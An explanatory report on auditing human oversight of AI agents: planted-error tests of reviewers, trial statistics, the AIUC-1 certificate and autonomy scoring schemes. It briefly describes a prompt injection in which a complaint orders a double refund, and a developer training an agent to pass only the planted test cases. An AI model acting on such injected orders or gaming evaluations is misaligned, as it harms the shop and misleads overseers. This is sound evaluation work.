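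In the undo test, the agent has already paid a wrong refund, and staff try to recover the money, correct the order record and retract the message to the customer. If they begin a minute after the payment, they may only have to cancel a pending transfer. Real mistakes may take days to surface, so the auditor should vary how long staff wait before starting. General figures on reversibility are little help in judging the shop's agent, which sends money and emails. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its public interface appeared irreversible, but nearly half of that traffic was software engineering, where restoring an old version is often easy.

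### Testing the reviewers

In the human half of the approval test, the auditor plants wrong refunds among the routine ones and counts how many the reviewers reject. Reid and colleagues recommend this for any approval process. If the planted cases come from the shop's own history, they advise taking ample time to work out the right answers first, then comparing them with what staff catch under a normal workload. *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information. The ICO also expects organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reason.

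Good planted errors are actions that are clearly wrong, such as a second refund for the same item or a refund that exceeds the purchase price. If people disagree about whether a refund is wrong, approving it doesn't show that a reviewer was careless. Such disagreement can be common. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52).

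Planted errors should also look normal. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. Each participant received some correct code, some with a silent defect that passed the available checks, and some that visibly failed. The team recorded participants' gaze, heart activity, clicks and task outcomes. Participants easily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they were highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. An auditor who plants refunds that trigger an error message would therefore overrate the staff, and asking reviewers how careful they were would not correct the rating.

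In the largest experiment with planted errors, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

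Anthropic ran the same commands through its automatic checker, which blocked 937 of them (89 percent). The checker blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people blocked six that the checker had allowed. Anthropic sells this product and published the comparison to explain why automatic checking was becoming the default, so an independent repeat would be useful. The testers were working in an unfamiliar environment with nothing of their own to lose, but they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. The exact share of commands that people blocked may not carry over to a shop, but it is low enough that an auditor shouldn't assume a reviewer will catch an obvious error.

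The article also reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review prompts, since most commands are probably safe. The gap between the two figures suggests that people may review a few substantial questions more carefully than many small ones, although plans also give users more to disagree with.

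Reviewers' habits may change over months as well as within a session. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The share of approvals rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. From the first to the last tenth, it rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient in general.

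Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation but acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality. All four agents that they analysed individually received updates during 2025, so the code may have improved, which would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Planted errors avoid this ambiguity, because the auditor knows which refunds are wrong and can repeat the test after six months.

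Time pressure can also lead people to approve requests carelessly, and a short audit can miss this. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something". The shop's test should include its busiest hours and the end of a shift. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load for each person and pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when requests exceed it. The auditor's results could help set that maximum, for example by showing how many requests a person can review before the catch rate drops.

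Planted errors must also be rare, or reviewers will start to expect them. With 200 approval requests a day, four of them planted errors, 100 trials take 25 working days. The auditor needs a safeguard that stops the planted refunds from being paid. The auditor should also count the legitimate refunds that reviewers reject, since a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every error.

Clicks and interruptions are easier to count, but they don't measure what share of wrong refunds the shop's staff would catch. The ICO, for example, does not regard it as meaningful human involvement when a hiring manager clicks to reject a candidate because of a low automated score. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new ones, but when Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, only 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent happened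 because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

### How many trials are enough

Imagine that the stop button works in every trial. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the highest *p* at which such a clean run would still happen 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. It is 4.9 percent after 60 such trials and 1.0 percent after 300. A single failure in 300 trials raises it to about 1.6 percent. Even a 1 percent failure rate may be too high for the shop, because the approval step would then fail on about two of its 200 daily requests.

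The formula assumes the trials are independent. Suppose the auditor runs each of ten refund requests 30 times. Repetition helps because the same agent can act differently from one run to the next. But if the outcome depends mostly on the request, the 300 trials contain little more information than ten, and ten clean trials give an upper bound of 25.9 percent. The same problem arises when one attentive employee makes all the decisions. Anthropic's experiment was stronger in this respect because each of its 1,053 testers faced a single planted command.

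The trials must also represent the agent's real work. If 5 percent of real requests contain photographs and the agent mishandles all of them, its true failure rate is at least 5 percent, however many text-only trials it passes. More trials of the same kind would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong number. Hawkins and colleagues want test cases to cover the safety requirements, the features of the operating domain, its scenarios and the rare but dangerous edge cases. An auditor who deliberately includes many edge cases should report those results separately, since the pass rate on unusually hard requests doesn't estimate the rate on ordinary ones. A sample of past requests also can't represent a fraudster who keeps trying new wordings until one works.

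The final table gives invented results for the shop, with 100 trials of each capability. The ranges are two-sided 95 percent confidence intervals, so the range for logs is slightly wider than the formula above would give. The ranges are reliable only if the trials are independent, which is doubtful for permissions because one badly written rule could have caused all ten failures.

| Capability | Pass share | 95 percent range | Main cause of failure |
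|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.90 | 0.82–0.95 | Refunds already in the queue still went out |
| Approve | 0.80 | 0.71–0.87 | Reviewers accepted planted errors |
| Limit permissions | 0.90 | 0.82–0.95 | The agent's account could change customers' bank details |
| Log | 1.00 | 0.96–1.00 | None |
| Escalate | 0.70 | 0.60–0.79 | The agent did not open the linked order |
| Undo | 0.20 | 0.13–0.29 | The money had already reached the customer |

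## AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

The refund shop's auditor had to devise every test and pass mark. A company that sells AI agents can instead apply for a ready-made certificate called AIUC-1. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025. Unlike the autonomy certificate that Feng and colleagues proposed, AIUC-1 is already in commercial use. Its holders include the accounting firm KPMG and the automation company UiPath.

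### What the standard asks for

AIUC develops the standard with a consortium of outside contributors. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that works on cloud and AI security, lists Stanford, MIT, Google Cloud, Cisco and itself among the contributors. But arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a software-quality website, describes the standard as a commercial initiative driven by a single small company.

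The requirements fall into six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Published counts differ. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 edition. Cabahu's *axigetik*, an advertisement for certification support, gives 51 requirements with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, which may explain part of the difference. Since half of the controls are optional, two certified agents may have had different audits, so a buyer needs the list of controls tested as well as the certificate.

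None of the six areas is devoted to human oversight. arc42 places oversight under accountability, with logs and audit trails, while the main requirement on unauthorised actions is under reliability. The table compares the most relevant requirements with the oversight capabilities in the refund audit. The wording of D003 comes from Aguardic, which sells software for meeting the standard. The rest comes from AIUC-1's *Accountability*, an unofficial online summary.

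| Requirement | What the company must do | Nearest oversight capability | What the refund auditor would still test |
|---|---|---|---|
| D003, unsafe tool calls | Prevent the agent from making unsafe or unauthorised calls to other software | Limit permissions | Whether the block holds when someone uses the agent's credentials directly |
| E001–E003, failure plans | Write plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and hallucinations, including whom to notify | Stop; undo | Whether staff can halt the agent and recover the money in time |
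| E004, accountability | Define who approves changes to the system, and sign code digitally before release | None directly | Whether employees reject wrong refunds |
| E015, activity logs | Record inputs, outputs and metadata in tamper-evident storage | Log | Whether someone who was absent can reconstruct a case |

The approval in E004 concerns changes to the software, such as a new version of the agent, so a vendor could meet it with an agent that never asks anyone before paying a $500 refund. The requirement on logs, however, goes further than the refund audit did, because tamper-evident storage would reveal whether anyone had altered the records.

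AIUC-1 also addresses the risk of weak escalation, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which makes a certified customer-service agent.

### One certification from start to finish

If the vendor of the shop's refund agent applies for the certificate, it first chooses an auditor that AIUC has accredited. Schellman, which specialises in cybersecurity audits, became the first accredited auditor in February 2026, and Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm, announced its full accreditation in November.

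The auditor and the vendor then agree on the scope. According to Sensiba, they define the product or agent, review the system's architecture and decide what evidence the auditor will need. Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define an AI agent, so the vendor can choose which of its products to submit, and with which tools and data flows. It could leave out a tool that reads customers' photographs, even if the shop uses that tool every day.

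Next, the vendor looks for gaps and closes them, which Schellman estimates takes about four to eight weeks, including scoping. AIUC's own team helps with this work, so AIUC is helping to prepare an agent that it will later test. Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai (2026), writes in *Schellman CEO*, an article for *Fortune*, that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls under review. Desai was discussing AI evaluators in general, but the point would apply to AIUC if its help included designing controls.

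The auditor also examines how the vendor runs the agent. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British standards body BSI, calls this part the operational controls audit and says it covers governance, policies and processes. Sensiba also reviews production code, configuration and logs. For the refund agent, the code could show whether the payment software enforces the $100 limit or the system prompt merely tells the agent to respect it.

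AIUC runs the technical tests itself. It gives the agent thousands of adversarial prompts, which Fieldguide (2026), a certified maker of audit software, describes as scenarios derived from real incidents. A test of the refund agent might use prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. For example, a customer's complaint could contain an order to pay the refund twice.

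The auditor sends its final report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. AIUC then repeats the technical tests at least once a quarter, and the auditor reviews the operational controls once a year. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the results of the latest retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

Quarterly tests suit a frequently updated product better than annual ones. But if the vendor replaces the model the day after a retest, the shop could use an untested configuration for almost three months. The certificate that Feng and colleagues proposed would avoid this problem, because such a change could invalidate it at once.

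AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1, so no separate authority vouches for their competence in this scheme. Schellman and Sensiba also hold accreditation from ANAB, an American accreditation board, but it covers audits against ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. The ANAB accreditation is good evidence that they can audit a management system.

### Who holds it, and what they have published

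CIO Influence's *UiPath Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* reports that UiPath announced its certificate in March 2026 after an audit by Schellman. Fieldguide followed in May and KPMG in August. BlackLine, which sells software to companies' finance departments, announced its certificate on November 18, according to Jason Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). All four presented themselves as the first of their kind to earn the certificate, for example the first enterprise automation platform or the first Big Four accounting firm. The certificate evidently has marketing value and is still new in each of these markets.

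The published figures are mostly counts of tests. KPMG (2026) reports that aIQ Capture, an AI platform it developed, went through more than 900 tests, covering areas such as hallucinations, high-risk topics, content safety and prompt injection. UiPath's agents faced more than 2,000 risk scenarios, according to ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, an unofficial wiki. A buyer would also need the number of failed tests to calculate a failure rate, and would need to know how many failures AIUC tolerates.

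Passing all 900 tests would be weaker evidence than it seems. The tests cover several subjects, so only some of them concern any one risk, and many may be variations on a single attack.

Adversarial prompts test the agent and the software around it, but not the people who supervise it. An agent could resist every prompt injection in AIUC's collection and still have reviewers who miss as much as most testers did in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands.

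### The joint offering with the accountants

In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body of American certified public accountants, announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination. Many software vendors already buy SOC 2 examinations to reassure their customers. The two organisations call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

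In a SOC 2 examination, licensed accountants assess a company's controls over its information systems against criteria from the AICPA. For the refund agent's vendor, they might check who can log in to the servers and how quickly former employees lose access. They then give a professional opinion on the controls in scope over a stated period. Control Institute's *Attestation Standards*, a glossary entry, explains that the result is an attestation report rather than a certification and doesn't guarantee the absence of security problems.

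The AIUC-1 half adds technical tests of the agent, repeated quarterly. These cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, which SOC 2 doesn't address. An accountant could find the vendor's servers well protected even though a customer can trick the agent into paying twice.

Companies could already obtain a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate separately. Fieldguide had a SOC 2 report and an ISO 42001 certificate before it earned AIUC-1. The joint offering may make the two easier to buy together, and the AICPA's involvement gives AIUC-1 some of the standing that a start-up's own standard lacks. However, the accountants' professional rules govern their SOC 2 opinion, and a buyer should check whether anyone applies comparable rules to AIUC's tests. The SOC 2 criteria may also change soon. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA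 opened a consultation on revised criteria in October.

When a vendor buys the package, both examinations focus on the vendor. The employees who approve refunds above $100 work for the shop, so both examinations could easily leave out their training, their workload and the number of wrong refunds they catch.

### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance runs an older scheme called the STAR Registry, a public list where providers document the security and privacy controls of their cloud and AI services. STAR for AI, the scheme's extension, draws on a catalogue called the AI Controls Matrix.

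The Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines for this catalogue rely heavily on documents. For legal and contractual duties, for example, the auditor examines how a provider identifies the rules that apply to it, looks for existing certificates, and reads contracts and records of earlier accessibility and usability tests. These steps help establish whether a company has an orderly process. AIUC-1 gives more direct evidence about the agent's behaviour because AIUC attacks the agent itself.

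Since June 2026, the alliance has let companies in the registry add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. The registry also accepts ISO 42001 certificates, so buyers can look up several certificates in one place. The mark requires no further test of the agent, and the alliance contributes to AIUC-1, so its recognition shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### What the certificate is worth

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents, but how much weight it deserves is less certain. Zeltser is concerned that the vendor has freedom over the scope and also picks the auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and promises of "fast and easy" audits have already hurt the credibility of SOC 2.

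Zeltser considers AIUC's multiple roles the most consequential problem. The company writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificate makes possible. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents, which gives it a reason to be strict, at least with the agents it insures.

The evidence behind a pass also varies by requirement. Some controls in the safety and society areas call for judgement, and Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy them. A buyer should therefore check which tests the vendor's agent underwent in those areas. Zeltser also recommends checking for an ISO 42001 certificate, since AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO 42001 covers the management system around it.

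Scope is probably the first thing for the shop to check. If the report covers the model version, tools and data flows the shop uses, its findings on tool calls and logs are relevant even if the shop distrusts AIUC's incentives. If the report refers only to "the agent", the shop can't tell whether the findings apply to its configuration.

### A pass and the permitted level of autonomy

AIUC-1, as its auditors describe it, certifies a defined agent but doesn't set a maximum autonomy level. Two refund agents could therefore both be certified even if one asks an employee before every payment and the other pays up to $500 on its own. Both could have sound restrictions on tool calls, complete logs and a written failure plan, and withstand the same attacks. A shop couldn't tell from the certificates which arrangement is safe.

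A pass is still stronger evidence than a document review alone, because the agent was also tested with attacks. But the decision about autonomy also depends on how much a mistake would harm this particular shop, whether the shop could undo it, and how many mistakes its staff would catch. A vendor's certificate can't answer these questions for every customer.

AIUC appears to regard autonomy as a separate source of risk. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC asks for indicators of exposure to highly autonomous systems. It also suggests classifying AI incidents by their source, such as human oversight, and by the type of failure, such as an unauthorised action or inadequate escalation. Researchers could use such records to check whether certified agents cause less harm than uncertified agents at the same autonomy level.

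In the meantime, the shop could use the audit report to help check whether the payment software blocks what the agent isn't allowed to do. If the report shows that the software reliably stops any unapproved payment above $100, the shop has a good reason to let the agent handle small refunds alone. It would still need to test its own reviewers before relying on them for large refunds.

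## Turning test results into a certified autonomy stage

The audit of the refund agent produced six pass rates, and the shop needs them turned into a single decision about the highest autonomy stage at which the agent may run. Whoever writes the formula for that decision has to choose the criteria, put the results on one scale, weight and combine them, and set cut-offs between the stages.

### Criteria, scale and weights

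The criteria are the six oversight capabilities. The auditor ran 100 trials of each, so the results are already on the same scale from 0 to 1: 0.90 for stopping the agent, 0.80 for approving its refunds, 0.90 for limiting its permissions, 1.00 for logs, 0.70 for escalation and 0.20 for undoing a wrong refund.

Equal numbers on this scale don't mean equal harm. If the stop button fails, a queue of wrong refunds may go out, while a gap in the log may only slow an investigation. Pass marks also discard information. With a ten-second limit, a stop that takes eleven seconds and one that takes an hour both count as failures.

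Designers give each capability *i* a weight *w*ᵢ that reflects its importance. The weights add up to 1, so six equally weighted capabilities each count for one sixth.

### Four ways to combine the results

If *x*ᵢ is the pass share for capability *i*, the common rules are:

- The weighted mean adds up the products *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.
- The geometric mean raises each *x*ᵢ to the power *w*ᵢ and multiplies the results.
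- The minimum takes the lowest *x*ᵢ and ignores the rest.
- A gated rule sets a separate minimum for each capability and refuses the stage if any capability falls short.

The first three rules produce a score, but the designer must still set cut-offs to convert it into a stage. If the designer divides the scale into five equal bands, stage 1 covers scores below 0.20, stage 2 starts at 0.20, and stage 5 starts at 0.80.

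| Rule | Calculation | Score | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.90 + 1.00 + 0.70 + 0.20) / 6 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Geometric mean | (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 1.00 × 0.70 × 0.20)^(1/6) | 0.67 | 4 |
| Minimum | Lowest of the six | 0.20 | 2 |

Averaging gives stage 4 because the other five capabilities average 0.86 and undo counts for only one sixth of the mean. If staff could never undo a refund, the mean would still be 0.72, and the agent would still reach stage 4.

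The geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so a very low score pulls it down more. At these results, a change of one percentage point in undo affects the overall score about as much as a change of five points in logs. If any capability never works, the overall score is zero. But the undo score of 0.20 is not low enough to matter much here, and it would have to fall to about 0.10 before the agent dropped to stage 3.

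Taking the minimum puts the agent in stage 2 because only its lowest score, for undo, counts. An agent that scored 0.20 on all six capabilities would also be in stage 2, even though it would be a much worse system. The undo score is also exactly on a cut-off, so one more failed trial would have put the agent in stage 1.

Whether a strong result should make up for a weak one depends on how the safeguards work together. If reviewers miss 20 percent of wrong refunds and staff fail to recover 80 percent of those, 16 percent of wrong refunds end as losses. Raising recovery to 95 percent would cut the losses to 1 percent with the same reviewers, so in this case better recovery would make up for weak review. The calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, which is doubtful because a fraud that fools a reviewer may also be discovered too late to recover the money. The equal-weight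 mean also gives a point for logs the same value as a point for undo, even though good logs can't return any money.

### How much the weights and criteria matter

If the other five capabilities are weighted equally, the weighted mean puts the agent at stage 4 when undo has a weight between roughly 9 and 39 percent. A lower weight raises the agent to stage 5, and a higher one drops it to stage 3. A developer could argue that 8 percent is enough because the shop rarely needs to undo refunds. That would be hard to disprove, because the test results don't determine the weights.

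Adding easy criteria has a similar effect. If the designer adds "the agent has a named owner" and "the agent has a version number", and the agent gets full marks on both, the mean rises from 0.75 to 0.81. The agent then reaches stage 5, although nobody has improved its safeguards. The geometric mean would need five such additions to reach stage 5. The results from the minimum and the gated rule would not change.

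Decimals can make these scores look more reliable than they are. With 100 independent trials of each capability, the sampling error in the mean score of 0.75 is only about 0.03 either way, but that margin doesn't account for the fact that somebody chose the weights. The minimum score tends to fall below the lowest true value because it is the lowest of several noisy results. If all six capabilities truly worked 90 percent of the time, the lowest of the six measured success rates would average about 0.86.

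### A gated formula for the refund agent

A gated formula can set different requirements for each stage and account for the limited number of trials. One version is:

certified stage = the highest *k* for which *L*ᵢ ≥ *t*(*i*, *k*) for every capability *i*.

*L*ᵢ is the lower confidence bound on capability *i*, here the lower end of the 95 percent range from the tests. The threshold *t*(*i*, *k*) is the lowest acceptable value for that capability at stage *k*. Using the lower bound puts the burden of proof on the applicant, who can raise the bound by running more trials or improving the system's performance.

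The thresholds should rise with the possible harm. Suppose that ten of the shop's 200 daily approval requests are wrong and that they average $300. If the reviewers approved them all, the shop would lose $3,000 a day. A shop that can tolerate losing $300 a day needs reviewers who catch at least 90 percent, so the threshold is 0.90. In general,

*t* = 1 − (tolerable loss / loss if the capability always failed).

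A jeweller with ten wrong refunds of $3,000 each and the same tolerance would need 0.99. This calculation excludes recovered money, which is reasonable for a shop that recovers so little.

The next table uses a threshold of 0.90 for approval at stage 4, and the other thresholds are invented. The table starts at stage 2 because the agent clears that stage.

| Capability | Lower bound | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
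|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Approve | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | None |
| Limit permissions | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Log | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Escalate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | None |
| Undo | 0.13 | None | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Some thresholds are missing because the stages depend on different safeguards. At level 2, an employee can still handle the payment step, so the shop has less need to undo the agent's payments. At level 5, people have only the logs and an off-switch, so approval and escalation no longer apply and the remaining safeguards need to be much more reliable. Stage 5 should also have a threshold for the agent's own accuracy, which none of the six capabilities covers.

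The agent gets stage 2, the same as under the minimum, but the table also shows what to fix. Undo is the only area keeping the agent out of stage 3. Stage 4, which the shop wanted, requires improvements in everything except the logs.

Suppose the shop delays each payment by two days, and staff can then undo 95 of 100 wrong refunds. The lower bound on undo rises to 0.89, and the gated formula gives stage 3. The minimum, now 0.70, gives stage 4. Both means rise to about 0.87 and give stage 5. At that stage, the shop would rely on an off-switch that failed in one trial out of ten.

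Because the thresholds are missing, a company with careless reviewers could fail stage 4 and still pass stage 5. These results are consistent, since an agent that is safe with no reviewers is also safe with careless ones. But a lax threshold at stage 5 would let a company avoid the test of its reviewers by asking for more autonomy.

Gates can also reject good systems. If every capability truly works 95 percent of the time and every threshold is 0.90, each capability needs at least 96 successes in 100 trials to pass. The chance of passing is about 44 percent for one capability and below 1 percent for all six. With 1,000 trials of each, the same system would almost certainly pass. When a threshold is high, a small test can't meet it even with a perfect score. The refund agent's flawless log score fails at stage 5 because raising the lower bound to 0.99 takes 368 flawless trials.

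Repeated attempts make a capability more likely to pass by chance. If its true pass rate is exactly at the threshold, it has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing on a single attempt, but as much as a 22 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. An auditor should therefore count every attempt, including the failed ones.

### Three published scoring schemes

Several schemes for scoring agents are already online, and they are useful as examples of design rather than as authorities. Future Proof Intelligence's *European AI Agent Certification Standard* (2026) describes one called Agent Certified, which is the publisher's own methodology, not an official EU standard. An assessor scores seven dimensions from 0 to 10, and the weighted total falls between 0 and 100. Trust and safety has a weight of 18 and governance 16. Context integrity, product maturity and the "autonomy envelope"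 (what the agent may do alone and what needs a person) have 14 each. Distribution control (who can use the agent) and integration with the company's other systems have 12 each.

Each tier also requires a minimum score, or floor, on every dimension. The next table lists the tiers from Agent Certified's *Certification Tier Specification* (2026) and adds a last column showing the total score of an agent that only just meets every floor.

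| Tier | Total score | Floor on every dimension | Total at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 35–54 | 4 | 40 |
| Advanced | 55–74 | 6 | 60 |
| Elite | 75–100 | 8 | 80 |

An agent that meets a tier's floors always has a high enough total for that tier, whatever the weights. The weights therefore matter only when an agent misses a floor, and then they can help it, because the floor rule limits the agent to the tier immediately below the one its total indicates. For example, an agent with 10 on six dimensions and 0 on the autonomy envelope, meaning no documented limit on its actions, has a total of 86. The rule moves it from Elite to Advanced, even though Advanced is supposed to require at least 6 on every dimension.

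The methodology doesn't apply the floors consistently to its own examples. It labels a customer service chatbot with a total of 63 as Advanced, but the chatbot scores only 5 for context integrity, so under the floor rule it should be Certified.

Future Proof Intelligence wants two assessors with the same evidence to agree within one point on each dimension. A one-point difference on every dimension would still change the total by 10, half the width of the Advanced band. When a score is at a floor, one point on a single dimension can change the tier.

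The autonomy envelope is the dimension closest to the refund audit. A score of 8 requires limits enforced in code, an off-switch that named non-technical staff can use within two minutes, and a tested way to reverse at least one kind of action. The rubric has no minimum success rate for reversals, so the shop, which has tested reversal, could meet that condition despite 80 failures in 100 trials. The tier doesn't cap an agent's freedom either. In one worked example, a fully autonomous trading agent reaches Elite with 93 points.

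AATCS's *The SOC 2 for AI Agents* advertises a certificate based on five dimensions, scored from 1 to 5: security, capability, data handling, operational compliance and governance. AATCS promises that a high score in one dimension cannot compensate for a failure in another. Its grades nevertheless combine an average with floors:

- Bronze requires an average of 3.0 and no dimension below 2.0.
- Silver requires an average of 4.0, no dimension below 3.0 and at least 3.5 for security.
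- Gold requires an average of 4.5, no dimension below 4.0 and at least 4.5 for security.

Above the floors, strong scores can still offset weak ones. An agent that scores 2 for operational compliance, which includes escalation and rollback, and 4 for everything else averages 3.6 and could earn Bronze. But on AATCS's own scale, a 2 means "significant gaps" that need repair before certification. A Bronze floor of 3.0 would remove this contradiction.

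The third scheme, *Governance Scoring*, documents a software tool that rates agents and sets their permitted autonomy directly from the rating. The rating is a weighted average of seven dimensions, each scored from 0 to 100. An agent may take limited autonomous actions at 41 points and act fully autonomously within policy at 61. The highest level, for work across teams, starts at 81.

The tool has no minimum score for any single dimension, so an agent with 0 for guardrails and full marks elsewhere would score 84 and reach the highest level. With 0 for both guardrails and permissions, it would score 66 and could still act fully autonomously. These are extreme cases, because the dimensions overlap and an agent without guardrails would also lose points for compliance.

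The name of an owner counts towards identity, auditability, compliance and lifecycle, which together carry 52 percent of the weight. The tool calculates the score at registration, and the score rises as the developer supplies more metadata. To help developers move an agent from "human-in-loop required" to limited autonomy, the documentation advises them to list the agent's tools, switch on audit logging and set a version string. These steps are sensible, but none shows that an employee can stop the agent or would notice a wrong refund. A tool like this is better suited to finding gaps in a company's inventory of agents than to granting those agents autonomy.

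There is little public evidence of how widely these schemes are used. By its own count, AATCS has 24 certified agents and 12 certified auditors, and a buyer can look up a certificate by number in its registry. The documentation for *Governance Scoring* lists no users. Future Proof Intelligence writes that most operators in its In Progress tier, just below Certified, move up within three to six months. But this claim appears in a version of its methodology published only a week after the first, so the figure can only be a forecast unless the company had assessed agents under an earlier arrangement.

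### The Defense Department's cybersecurity score

The US Defense Department has a more developed scoring rule for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme scores computer security rather than AI, but it also has to turn many findings into one permission.

eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out the rule as of June 2026. At the programme's second level, a contractor starts with 110 points, one for each security requirement, and loses 5, 3 or 1 points for each one it hasn't met. The deduction is 5 if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of sensitive data, 3 if the effect would be specific and confined, and 1 if it would be limited or indirect. Contractors can get partial credit for only two requirements, multi-factor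 authentication and encryption. Without an up-to-date security plan, the assessor can't complete the assessment at all.

The list contains 44 requirements worth up to 5 points, 14 worth 3 and 51 worth 1, plus the security plan, which has no point value. Scores can fall to −203. A contractor that met all but the 44 most serious requirements would meet 60 percent of the list but score −110.

Deductions alone would let many small successes outweigh a serious failure, so the rule adds other conditions. CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, an unofficial copy of the regulation, lists those for a temporary pass called conditional status. The contractor needs at least 88 points, which is 80 percent of the maximum, and may postpone only requirements worth one point, with an exception for encryption. A contractor that has missed 22 one-point requirements may therefore qualify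 with a score of 88, while one that has missed a single five-point requirement normally can't, even though it scores 105.

A similar rule might let the shop run the refund agent at stage 4 while adding a missing field to its logs, but not while the stop button fails. The Defense Department's deductions are easier to defend than the weights of the three AI schemes, because each deduction corresponds to a stated consequence. The values 5, 3 and 1 are still a judgement, and a serious gap may matter more than five minor ones.

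The scoring rule remains in place, but the department has suspended the next phase of outside checks, which was due to begin on November 10. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), published under the department's new name, the Department of War, announced the suspension in July. Contractors must still assess themselves, and the government will carry out selected assessments. The department said it suspended the phase because prohibitive compliance costs and red tape were driving innovative companies out of defence work.

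In September, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that it had received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that more than half of the respondents favoured the pause and some reform. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that Davies wants to move away from checks at a single point in time and argued that "compliance doesn't equal security". She also complained that CMMC never mentions how to make a manufacturing line resilient to cyberattacks. A formula can't make up for a missing criterion. By late October, the department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

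### False and uncertain scores

A scoring rule also depends on honest inputs. In January 2021, the defense contractor MORSECORP reported a cybersecurity score of 104. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142, but it didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* describes the settlement that followed a whistleblower's lawsuit.

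The 246-point gap is far larger than any plausible disagreement over weights could produce. An outside assessment exposed the gap but did not by itself correct the official record, because the consultant reported to the company. A certification scheme for agents would be safer if the auditor sent the results to the certificate issuer as well as to the company.

*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey of 302 contractors published by CyberSheath, a company that sells help with compliance. The average self-reported score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026, while the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident in their score's accuracy fell from 89 to 65 percent. This fall doesn't prove that the scores became less accurate, because contractors may have learned how demanding the requirements are, especially with outside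 assessments approaching. But it suggests that a rising average is weak evidence of better security when the people reporting the scores doubt them.

An agent's developer can distort a score without lying. If the planted errors are always duplicate refunds, the developer can train the agent to escalate duplicates and ignore other frauds. If a scheme rewards written policies, the developer can write more of them. Gates limit how far such gains can hide a weakness elsewhere, but the developer can still inflate the score on a gated test, so the auditor needs cases that the developer hasn't seen.

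### When a stage should expire

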